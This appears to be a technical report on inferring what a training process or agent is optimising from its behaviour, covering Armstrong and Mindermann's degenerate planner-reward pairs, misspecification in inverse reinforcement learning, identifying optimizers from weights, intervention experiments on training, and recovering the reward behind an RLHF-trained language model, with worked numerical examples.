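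This is a problem for a helper who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors about a policy's shortfall, which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would under the same reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

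The paper's main claim is that preferring simpler explanations does not overcome this theorem, though it does overcome many others of its kind. That preference is the obvious remedy because a planner that ignores its reward seems implausible.

### The argument from simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They then consider three "degenerate" pairs, each of which anyone could construct from the policy alone:

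- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

A hypothetical example shows why degenerate planner-reward pairs are close to the simplest possible. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 10,000 bits long, and applying a planner to a reward takes 50 bits of code. Any pair that produces the policy must then be at least 9,950 bits long, because adding those 50 bits to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of fewer than 10,000 bits. If building a degenerate pair from the policy also takes 50 bits, that pair needs at most 10,050 bits,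 which is within 100 bits of the simplest pair.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward produces another rival explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, a person who wants money and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like a person who wants to be poor and gets every decision backwards. The second description only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two have nearly the same length.

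Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity not only fails to exclude the degenerate pairs but would also exclude the reasonable one. A reasonable account of a person has to specify their biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, between people and within one person on different occasions, so any particular account contains choices that the policy does not determine. They conjecture that these details and choices make the reasonable pair longer to describe than the degenerate ones. Their support for this is qualitative and rests on the intricacy of human bias and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

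### Optimizers in place of planners

In a training process, the optimizer corresponds to the planner and the loss to the reward. Each of the planner-reward pairs therefore has a counterpart consisting of an optimizer and a loss.

| Optimizer | Objective |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The loss L, to be lowered |
| Makes the observed updates whatever loss it receives | Zero |
| Picks the update with the highest score | A score of 1 for the update that training makes, 0 for any other |
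| Picks the update with the lowest score | A score of −1 for the update that training makes, 0 for any other |
| Gradient ascent | −L |

The last row matters when someone wants to know what the training was for, even though lowering L and raising −L are the same thing. Suppose an engineer means to maximise a score but leaves out a minus sign. The script then lowers the score, making exactly the same updates as a correct script written to minimise it, so nobody could discover the mistake from the updates alone.

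The zero-loss row needs only a few more lines of code than the original training script. Its optimizer can contain the entire script, including the loss, and discard any loss it receives from outside. Storing a recording of the updates would usually take far more space than the script and its data. For a model with a billion parameters, 100,000 updates at two bytes per number fill 200 terabytes. But Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, so the size of the recording doesn't matter when a shorter program produces the same updates.

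The results about degenerate and sign-flipped pairs carry over to training because their proofs require only that a policy exists, human or not, and that the language can express some basic operations briefly. The formal setting has discrete states and deterministic policies, which suits a computer running with a fixed random seed.

The conjecture is harder to extend to training processes. Plain gradient descent takes one line of code, and Adam takes a few lines with four constants. Every pair's description has to include the training data in some form, because the updates depend on the data. The true pair may also contain details that the updates never use, such as the constant 12.5 in the one-parameter loss, but these add little complexity. So for a typical training script, the true pair is probably about as simple as the degenerate ones. Preferring simpler pairs would then neither single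 out the true pair nor rule it out, as it would for a human if the conjecture is right. A long run that engineers repeatedly stopped and adjusted by hand would be closer to the human case.

Pairs that tie in this sense may still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior gives a pair with a K-bit description a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so a 100-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. The prior could therefore strongly favor one pair among those that Armstrong and Mindermann count as comparable.

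However, which description is shortest depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for gradients, "descend L" might be the shortest description of a large network's updates. In the one-parameter model, the formula 1.1 − 0.5w gives every update and is shorter than any description that mentions two examples and a squared error. One could even design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence and exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the basic operations add no more than some intuitively small number of bits, but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. This is a problem both for the theorem, which requires a reasonable language, and for anyone who uses simplicity to choose the true pair, who must justify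 trusting the language that favours it.

### Other ways to exclude the degenerate pairs

Running time does not separate the pairs either. A greedy optimizer would normally have to compare every possible update, which means running the update rule 65,536 times for one step even with a single parameter stored in 16 bits. But Armstrong and Mindermann show how to avoid these repeated runs. If the planner can read the source code of the reward, it can recognise the form "1 for whatever this policy does", extract the policy and run it once. The planner that ignores its reward takes no extra time.

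One suggestion is that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, each of which puts nearly all the complexity in either the planner or the reward. It should still allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observations alone cannot supply. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Attempts to learn the planner from data have had mixed success. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and co-authors tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

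For training, a few assumptions rule out most of the unwanted explanations. If the objective must depend only on the parameters, an observer can discard "make this update", which scores the update itself. If the optimizer must lower any ordinary loss it receives, the observer can discard the replaying optimizer and gradient ascent. To discard an optimizer that works normally except for a special case built around one loss, the observer must also require the optimizer to be short on its own. Even all three assumptions don't settle the weight-decay case, where both optimizers are short and respond to the loss.

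These assumptions have better support than their human counterparts. Nobody has ever examined a person's true planner and reward, but engineers write optimizers and losses every day and publish many of them. An observer can study which ones are common. That knowledge comes from outside the updates, but it is ordinary evidence about how people build training processes. (Reading the code of the process itself would be more direct still.)

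### When the assumed model is wrong

An observer's assumptions about how an agent's policy depends on its reward may be false. Skalse and Abate (2022) study the consequences in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the observer assumes the behavioural model f, but the agent's real model is g. The agent has reward R and follows the policy g(R), and the observer finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The assumed model is robust if R̂ is always close enough to R. They count R̂ as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as R or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

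Under either standard, the model of exact optimality is not robust to any error. It assumes that every observed action is optimal, so any mistake counts as evidence of a preference.

The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent chooses better actions exponentially more often, is much more robust to errors in the observer's assumptions. If the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will infer a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the noise has some other form. But the observer will rank the other policies correctly only if its sole mistake is the amount of noise. The most frequent action is the best one under any such noise, but the frequencies of worse actions show how much worse they are only if the noise has the assumed form. With the entropy-regularised model, too, the observer gets the whole ranking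 right only if the amount of noise is its sole mistake.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law. The 2022 paper suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is not guaranteed. If potential shaping leaves a model unchanged, then any error in the discount factor, however small, means that no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the error in the inferred reward, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. The same holds for any error in the transition law if redistribution over next states leaves the model unchanged.

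A training process treated as a planner shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent can choose any update, its reward is −L(θ′), and its discount factor is 0.9. The observer believes that the discount factor is 0.91. One reward that fits the agent's behaviour under this belief is

181 L(θ′) − 200 L(θ),

because, at 0.91, potential shaping turns it into −L(θ′). At 0.9, the same kind of shaping turns it into +L(θ′). An agent with the true discount factor and the inferred reward would therefore raise the loss as far as it could. An error of 0.01 has reversed the objective.

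The example needs large coefficients that almost cancel. The 2024 paper notes that restricting the possible rewards might avoid such results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction. An observer who allowed only multiples of L(θ′) would get the sign right here. Experiments are also somewhat reassuring. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and co-authors confirmed in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but found that a more accurate model can reduce them.

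The theorem about the transition law matters little for training, since the observer knows that the new parameters are the old ones plus the update. A third theorem in the 2024 paper applies more directly. It shows that, under any continuous behavioural model, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost the same policies. For example, a noisy agent with λ = 1 that chooses between two updates, one worth 0.001 more than the other, picks the better one with probability 0.50025. If the values were swapped, it would pick that same update with probability 0.49975. The observer needs about four million choices to bring the standard error down to 0.00025, and could still easily get the preference backwards. Stochastic gradient descent near a minimum is similar, with a small average update and a lot of noise. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and a strong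 preference for one update can be detected quickly.

### Sign descent mistaken for gradient descent

An observer who treats training as gradient following has no discount factor to get wrong, but can be wrong about the optimizer. Sign descent is an optimizer that moves every parameter by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, ignoring how steep the slope is. Let the loss be

50x² + y²/2,

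with a step of 0.1 and a start at (1, 1). The gradient there is (100, 1), but sign descent moves both parameters by −0.1. It travels down the diagonal and reaches the minimum at (0, 0) in ten steps. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would multiply x by −9 at every step and diverge.

Now suppose an observer knows the update at every point and assumes the rule is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Dividing the updates by −0.1 gives a slope of +1 or −1 for each parameter. Integrating these slopes along a path gives the objective |x| + |y|.

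| Point (x, y) | True loss | Inferred objective |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 50 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1/101, 100/101) | 0.495 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The inferred objective has the right minimum, so the observer can predict where unrestricted training will end. But it ranks other points incorrectly. The true loss is 25 times as high at (0.5, 0) as at (0, 1), yet the inferred objective is lower at (0.5, 0).

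The mistake about the optimizer does no harm until someone uses the inferred objective for a new purpose. Suppose an engineer requires x and y to be non-negative and sum to 1, perhaps because they are shares of a fixed budget. The inferred objective equals 1 everywhere on this segment, so it gives no reason to prefer any point. But the true loss is lowest at x = 1/101 and 101 times as high at x = 1.

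A wrong assumption about the optimizer can also change the inferred minimum. In the first example, an observer who overlooked the weight decay would put the minimum of L at 2 instead of 2.2.

The observer might doubt that the objective is |x| + |y|, because the steps do not shrink as training approaches the minimum and the function has a sharp corner there, whereas many losses are smooth. But engineers sometimes penalise the absolute values of parameters, so the corner does little to rule out |x| + |y|.

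The test for gradient fields sometimes exposes the mistake. The updates pass it here only because the loss has no term combining x and y. If the loss is x² + xy + y² instead, the sign of the slope in x changes across the slanting line 2x + y = 0. Integrating the supposed gradient anticlockwise around the rectangle with opposite corners (−1.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2.5) then gives −0.5, whereas a true gradient would give zero. To detect this, the observer has to compare updates from both sides of the line. Testing the Jacobian at individual points could easily miss it, because the updates are constant on each side and their derivatives there are zero.

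Knowing the true optimizer would not be enough for the observer to identify the true loss. Under sign descent, the updates depend only on whether each slope is positive, negative or zero, so 50x² + y²/2, x² + y² and x⁴ + y² all fit the same updates. The observer is left with a large class of possible objectives under the correct assumption, even though the false assumption gave a single answer, up to a constant.

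*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) shows that a single objective is compatible with infinitely many update rules, because the direction of steepest descent depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distances between parameter settings. It also shows that for any smooth function that small updates always lower, some metric makes those updates steepest descent on that function, at least away from the points where training comes to rest.

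### Recognising an optimizer from its results

An observer who can list the plausible optimizers can try to identify which one is in use. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial networks to prepare for experiments on brains. They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four learning rules. Two of the rules, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam, use the true gradient of the loss. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, carry error signals backwards through a separate set of connections, so their updates only approximate the gradient or replace it with something else.

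The networks had ten architectures and learned four tasks, three with images and one with spoken words in noise. The researchers saved each network every five passes through the training data, which gave 21 snapshots per run. For each layer, they computed summary statistics, such as the median and variance of the weights. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from how these statistics changed. The classifiers received no information about the loss or the architecture.

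Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), rarely mistook one rule for another, and it did about as well using the weights alone as using the activity of the units. Each example was a single layer, so layers from the same network could have appeared in both the training and test data, making the test too easy. The random forest did only slightly worse on a stricter test that held out every network of one architecture. It had more trouble generalizing to new tasks, particularly from supervised learning to a self-supervised loss, or from deep networks on large tasks to shallow networks on a small one.

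When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse Adam with momentum. Their learning rates were very different (0.001 and 0.125 in one common setting), while Adam and feedback alignment had the same learning rate. A classifier that relied mainly on the learning rate would have confused Adam with feedback alignment instead. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that the classifiers respond more to the direction of the updates than to their size. If so, they are better at detecting whether updates follow the true gradient than what the optimizer did to the gradient afterwards, though both matter for recovering the objective.

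A few snapshots spread widely over training were more useful than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on one third of a run did worse on the other thirds. Measurement noise quickly made the weights unreliable as evidence, which is a problem for neuroscientists but not for an observer with an exact record of the parameters.

The experiment succeeds where Armstrong and Mindermann predict failure because it starts with a list of four rules and hundreds of labelled runs. The list is a strong assumption. It excludes the replaying optimizer and gradient ascent on −L, which a classifier could not distinguish from the real rule even if they were on the list, because all three produce the same weights. The classifier must also assign every run to one of the four rules, so it would mislabel a run trained with sign descent, which is not on the list.

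Correctly identifying the optimizer helps more for some optimizers than for others. With ordinary momentum, the observer can recover the gradient by subtracting 0.9 times the previous update from the current one and dividing by minus the learning rate. In the earlier momentum run, the first two updates were 0.6 and 0.84, so the gradient at w = 1.6 was (0.84 − 0.54)/(−0.1) = −3. Adam largely cancels the size of each parameter's gradients, so multiplying all of one parameter's gradients by 100 makes almost no difference to the updates. Starting from the same point with empty buffers, Adam takes practically the same path on 50x² + y²/2 as on x²/2 + y²/2, so an observer who knows the optimizer is Adam still can't tell from that path which loss it was lowering.

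## Repeated runs and changed conditions

Running Adam again from a different starting point wouldn't distinguish those two losses either, because Adam cancels the factor of 100 wherever it starts. More runs do provide other information missing from the record, and an observer who can intervene in training can resolve some ambiguities that observation alone can't. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

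### What repeated runs cover

A training run shows the update rule only at the parameter settings it passes through. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the same limit for ordinary agents. A recorded path shows the agent's policy only in the states on that path, so a reward remains possible if the policy can be filled in for the other states in a way that makes it optimal under that reward.

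Repeating a run with the same start and random seed produces an exact copy, which gives the observer no new information. A new seed changes the order of the examples. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, drawing the first example moves w a fifth of the way towards 3, and drawing the second moves it four-fifths of the way towards 2. A run from w = 1 therefore soon enters the interval between 2 and 3 and never leaves it. Given enough time, it passes arbitrarily close to every point in the interval, though it spends half its time between 2 and 2.2. The observer can then estimate the average update, and so the slope of the loss, anywhere from 2 to 3. But if the loss had a second, much deeper minimum at w = 8, the observer could never detect it from this noise.

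A new initialisation gives a new path. Full-batch gradient descent from w = 10 goes to 6.1 and then 4.15, so the observer learns the slope at those points too. The observer would still miss a narrow dip at w = 8, because the first step jumps over it. Engineers tend to draw all their starting points from one distribution, and every run heads for low loss, so a thousand ordinary runs may cover little more of the parameter space than ten. The passive Langevin method of Krishnamurthy and Yin has the same limit, since it can reconstruct a loss only where its randomly started learners go.

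Knowing the shape of the loss can make up for poor coverage. If the observer knows that the one-parameter loss is quadratic, the first two updates are enough to find its curvature and minimum. The updates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the slope changes from −6 to −3 as w moves from 1 to 1.6, which gives a curvature of 5 and a minimum at 2.2. With n parameters, n + 1 successive updates are enough if the curvature is different along each principal axis of the loss and the run starts away from the minimum along every axis. A model with a billion parameters would need about a billion updates, and its loss would not be quadratic.

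Suppose the observer can set the parameters to any values and see the next update. The observer can then learn the whole update rule, as the identifiability theorems assume. According to Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, the value function v of a noisy agent could still be any function. Further runs under the same conditions cannot narrow it down.

### Which ambiguities experiments can remove

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which an agent acts. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal in each one and that its reward depends only on the state and never changes. They divide the ambiguity about the reward into two kinds.

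No experiment can remove "representational" ambiguity. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, and Amin and Singh prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by a positive scale factor and an added constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, so Amin and Singh only ask for a method that identifies rewards that aren't constant.

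"Experimental" ambiguity comes from a poor choice of environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y might have a smaller reward, but the agent's behavior in this maze wouldn't show it. The experimenter could move the walls so that x takes at least 11 steps to reach and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with x's.

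A few experiments are enough if there are no restrictions on the environments. The observer first pairs the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state. With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state and another ten find the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the reward of its current state is 70% of the way from worst to best. The observer can adjust α in all the states at once, so ten more experiments determine every reward to within a thousandth of the range.

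Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many methods that used a single maze, and even the best got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. Their remedy is to choose each new maze to maximise the number of candidate rewards it is sure to eliminate. A sequel, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), points out that earlier work with several environments aimed only to imitate the agent in those environments, not to generalise to new tasks.

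### Two environments and one reward

For noisy agents, Cao and colleagues usually need only two environments, even though the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Let the first environment have discount factor γ and the second γ̃, and write E and Ẽ for averages over the next state in each. Theorem 1 gives the reward twice, once from each policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

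f(s, a) = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)].

The reward is the same in both environments, so the right-hand sides must be equal. The observer knows both policies, so the only unknowns are the two value functions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 linear equations in 2,000 unknowns.

If the equations had two solutions, the differences between them, w for the first value function and w̃ for the second, would satisfy

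w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every s and a.

Constant functions always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if at least one of w and w̃ is constant in every solution. In that case, v and the reward are each determined up to an added constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both policies.

The two-state example shows the theorem at work, because crossing the wires in A makes the environments value-distinguishing. An agent with the myopic reward then keeps its old policy, whereas one with the round-trip reward sends "go" in A about three times in a million and returns from B 98% of the time. If l(A) and l(B) are the new log odds of "go" over "stay" in A and of returning over staying in B, the equations reduce to

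v(B) − v(A) = [l(B) − l(A) + ln 4] / 1.8,

where v is the value function before the change. This gives 0 for the first agent and 10 for the second, which are the correct values.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same condition through potential shaping. Each environment leaves the observer with a set of rewards that differ by shaping. A false reward survives both experiments only if some potential Φ in the first environment and some potential Ψ in the second change the true reward in exactly the same way:

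γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ̃Ẽ[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s).

If only constant potentials do this, the two sets share only the true reward and copies of it shifted by a constant.

Some pairs of environments fail the condition. For example, two environments that differ only in their discount factor fail it if the states split into two groups and every move goes from one group to the other. Other pairs satisfy the condition but are of little practical use. Cao and colleagues note that the answer's stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they magnify errors. In the two-state example, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough in theory, but an error of 0.01 in the logarithm of one probability can then shift the inferred v(B) − v(A) by about 0.9. If the discount factor changes to 0.5 instead, the same error shifts it by only about 0.01.

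The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged under every transition law, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved. Only a change in the discount factor can then reveal the shaping. A training process rewarded for improvement, L(θ) − L(θ′), and one rewarded for low loss, −(1 − γ)L(θ′), would therefore still behave identically if someone altered the effect of their updates, as long as both rewards depend on the parameters each update actually produces.

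### An update rule that does not react

For a training process, the transition law is θ′ = θ + Δ. An experimenter can change it by intercepting each update and doubling it before applying it, so that θ′ = θ + 2Δ. We can check that this satisfies the condition of Cao and colleagues. With the same discount factor in both environments, setting Δ = 0 gives w = w̃. The condition then becomes w(θ + Δ) = w(θ + 2Δ) for every θ and Δ, and since any two points can play these roles, w must be constant. (This ignores the edges of the grid of parameters.)

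Gradient descent computes the same update at a given θ whether or not someone doubles it afterwards. Its later updates will differ, because the parameters end up somewhere else, but the update rule is the same. The two policies are therefore equal, their logarithms cancel, and v must be constant. What remains is

f(θ, Δ) = λ log π(Δ|θ) + constant.

The theorem gives a unique answer, that the process's objective is to make its own updates. It gives the same answer for any update rule that doesn't react to the change, including the two models that spiral towards zero without descending any function. The observer already knew log π, so the experiment reveals nothing new about L.

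For noisy gradient descent, the theorem returns the reward that we found earlier with v = 0,

−(λ/2σ²)|Δ + η∇L(θ)|² + constant.

This reward contains the gradient of the loss, and the observer can extract it just as before. But an agent with this reward isn't trying to minimise L. Suppose the experimenter reverses every update instead of doubling it. In the one-parameter model without noise, w goes from 1 to 0.4, −0.5 and −1.85, and the loss rises from 4 to 8.5, 18.6 and 41.4. The agent still receives the highest possible reward at every step, because it is still issuing the gradient step. An agent that was trying to minimise the loss, and knew about the reversal, would reverse its commands.

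The quadratic example makes the contrast exact. A planner that paid 0.5θ² + Δ² at each step, with no discounting, chose the update −0.5θ, the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Now let the parameters move by bΔ when the planner commands Δ, and let it still pay Δ² for the command. If the lowest total cost from θ is Pθ², the planner minimises

0.5θ² + Δ² + P(θ + bΔ)²,

which gives Δ = −[bP/(1 + b²P)]θ and P = 0.5 + P/(1 + b²P). With b = 2, P is about 0.68 and the coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.37.

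| Factor b applied to each update | Planner's command | Gradient descent's command | Distance from the minimum after one gradient-descent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5θ | −0.5θ | 1.5 times as far |
| 0.5 | −0.59θ | −0.5θ | 75% remains |
| 1 | −0.5θ | −0.5θ | 50% remains |
| 2 | −0.37θ | −0.5θ | None remains |
| 5 | −0.19θ | −0.5θ | 1.5 times as far, on the other side |

In the doubled case, gradient descent happens to reach the minimum in one step, but its total cost is 0.75θ², against the planner's 0.68θ², because its command is larger than optimal. With b = 5, gradient descent diverges, while the planner does not. The two rules agree only at b = 1, so an observer can't distinguish them from a record of ordinary training but can do so by changing b once.

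A one-step agent whose objective depended on the consequences of its update would also react. If it uses only the slope and is penalised for the size of its command, it doubles the command when it learns that updates will have twice the effect. If it is penalised for the actual movement instead, it halves the command. Gradient descent does neither, so the earlier description of it as a one-step optimiser holds under the changed conditions only if both the slope term and the penalty are calculated from the commanded update, regardless of where the parameters end up.

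Someone who still believes that the process wants low loss has two replies. One is that its reward changed along with the transition law. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always remains optimal under a new transition law if the reward changes by

γE[V(s′)] − γẼ[V(s′)],

where V is the original value function and Ẽ averages over the next state under the new law. The unchanged updates are therefore compatible with almost any original reward, as long as a second reward takes over when the experiment begins. This is logically possible but contrived, since the new reward has to cancel the experimenter's change exactly.

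The better reply is that gradient descent receives no information about the doubling and has no procedure for using such information. Cao and colleagues' theorem is about agents that have each solved their own problem in their own environment. A planner unaware of the doubling would also keep commanding −0.5θ. Failure to react is therefore strong evidence against an aim only when the process could have learned about the change.

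### Processes that do react

Some optimizers test the result of a step before choosing it. An exact line search searches along the gradient for the step length that gives the lowest loss. In the one-parameter model, it commands an update of 1.2 from w = 1 and reaches 2.2. If updates have double the effect, it commands 0.6 and still reaches 2.2. It adjusts correctly only if it measures the loss where the parameters actually land. If it tests steps on a separate copy of the model, to which the doubling doesn't apply, it still commands 1.2, and w lands at 3.4, where the loss is 4 again.

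A method that needs less computation starts with the ordinary gradient step and halves it until the loss falls. If updates have twice the effect, the method doesn't react, because the first step still lowers the loss, to 0.4. If they have five times the effect, the first command of 0.6 would take w to 4 and raise the loss to 8.5, so the method cuts the command to 0.3, which takes w to 2.5 and lowers the loss to about 0.63. An experimenter who tried only doubling would wrongly conclude that this method never adapts. The method only compares losses, so even when it reacts, the observer can't distinguish L from its logarithm or any other increasing function of L.

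Engineers can adjust a plain optimizer when conditions change. If gradient descent diverges because every update has five times its usual effect, someone will probably notice and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02, after which the parameters move exactly as they did originally. The optimizer and the engineers have adapted as a system, although the optimizer alone would have continued to diverge. The events that prompt engineers to intervene are also evidence about their aims. If they retune the run when the error on held-out data rises, even though the training loss is still falling, they care about something that isn't in the training loss.

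*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency by this kind of reaction, proposing that an agent is a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. One of its examples of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's position is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. In the quadratic example, gradient descent is like the rock, because its updates match the planner's only for one combination of learning rate and curvature.

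Their method can also separate what an agent values from what it uses as a means. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and the left-hand square otherwise. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped more often than not, a mouse that knew this would set off to the left. But if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop reacting to the ice. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

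Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent when the training process is included, but they don't generally count the trained policy, because it is frozen and can't adapt. Gradient descent fails the doubled-update test because the action there is a parameter update, and the rule for choosing updates stays the same. But training does adapt if the action is the choice of a policy for the robot. When someone crosses the robot's wires and trains it again on a reward for being at the dock, the new policy sends the opposite signals. An observer can therefore apply Amin and Singh's experiments to a training process by treating each complete run as one choice and changing the robot's environment between runs. These experiments use the policies that training produces, and they work only if training gets close to an optimal policy each time.

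The definition has several weaknesses as a test of objectives. Leaving a variable out of the model can change the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model omits what the agent really values, their procedure gives that role to whatever directly influences it. If engineers care about sales but the model contains only held-out accuracy, the engineers will appear to value accuracy for its own sake. The level of detail matters too. In actor-critic training, a critic estimates rewards and an actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. A detailed model treats these as two agents, one aiming for accurate estimates and the other for high ratings, while a coarser model treats them as a single agent seeking reward. Two agents that share a goal can also appear as one, which could easily happen with a training process and the people who run it.

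Failing the test doesn't rule out a reward either. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some reward-seeking learners, including Q-learning, ignore changes to how their chosen actions are carried out, while others adapt to them. Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent responds optimally to every intervention when they prove that their procedure finds the right agents. Whether an unfamiliar training process responds this way is a large part of what the observer wants to find out.

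### What the logs of an adaptive learner leave out

An observer who has only a log can't double a learner's updates, but might try to calculate the effect of such a change. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows how far such calculations can go. The paper is about the effects of data, not objectives, and examines how the final model would have differed if the learner had given more or less weight to one interaction during training.

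One method is replay, in which the analyst changes the weight of that interaction and then trains the learner on the same later data as before. If the later data don't depend on the learner, as with a fixed set of photographs, replay gives the right answer once the analyst averages over the data that might have come next. But a robot that learns from its own attempts collects different data after a different update. Rege proves that, in general, no amount of information from replay can correct for this, because replay doesn't show how the altered learner would change the data. Every possible continuation of the original run can have the same probability in two environments, and the altered learner can respond to each one in the same way, yet the effect on the final model can differ.

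The error can be serious. In some learning problems with only two rounds, replay implies that giving an interaction extra weight makes the final model worse on average, when it actually makes the model better. If the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choices, the error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so replay is a good approximation for small enough steps.

Rege also identifies a class of problems in which the log is sufficient. The learner must affect later data only through its actions, and the analyst must know the update rule and the probability of each action at each parameter setting. The analyst can then reweight the recorded continuations. If the altered learner would take a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the original took it with probability 0.3, that step doubles the weight of the record. The method also requires that the original learner had some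 chance of doing everything the altered one might do, and that the log contains enough information to score the final model. It fails if the learner's parameters affect later situations in some unknown way, for example through an automatic curriculum that selects each task based on the current model.

The doubled-update test has the same difficulty when a robot gathers its own data. Doubled updates may soon produce a policy that takes actions the original policy almost never took, and the log will contain little or no information about what happens after those actions. A network training on fixed data avoids this problem, because anyone with the data and the code can compute the whole doubled run.

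## What the finished model and the source code add

Someone with the source code can read it as well as run it, and someone with the finished model can watch how it behaves. A full record of training already includes the finished model, because the model's parameters are the last entry. But most people who want to know what a model was trained for have no such record, and can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

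### Inferring the reward behind a language model

Engineers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting version. If β sets the size of the penalty, the best language model for this objective gives response y to prompt x with probability

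π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting version, R is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This is again the formula for a noisy agent, here in a one-step process where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Because there is no next state, the reward is determined except for the scale β and a constant added for each prompt. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt politely or rudely with equal probability, and the trained model is polite 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the polite answer must score 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22 more than the rude one. The observer can't tell whether that polite answer scores more than a polite answer to another prompt.

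The formula assumes that training has reached the optimum. If training stopped when the model was polite 70% of the time, the observer would infer a reward difference of only 0.08, even though the reward was the same.

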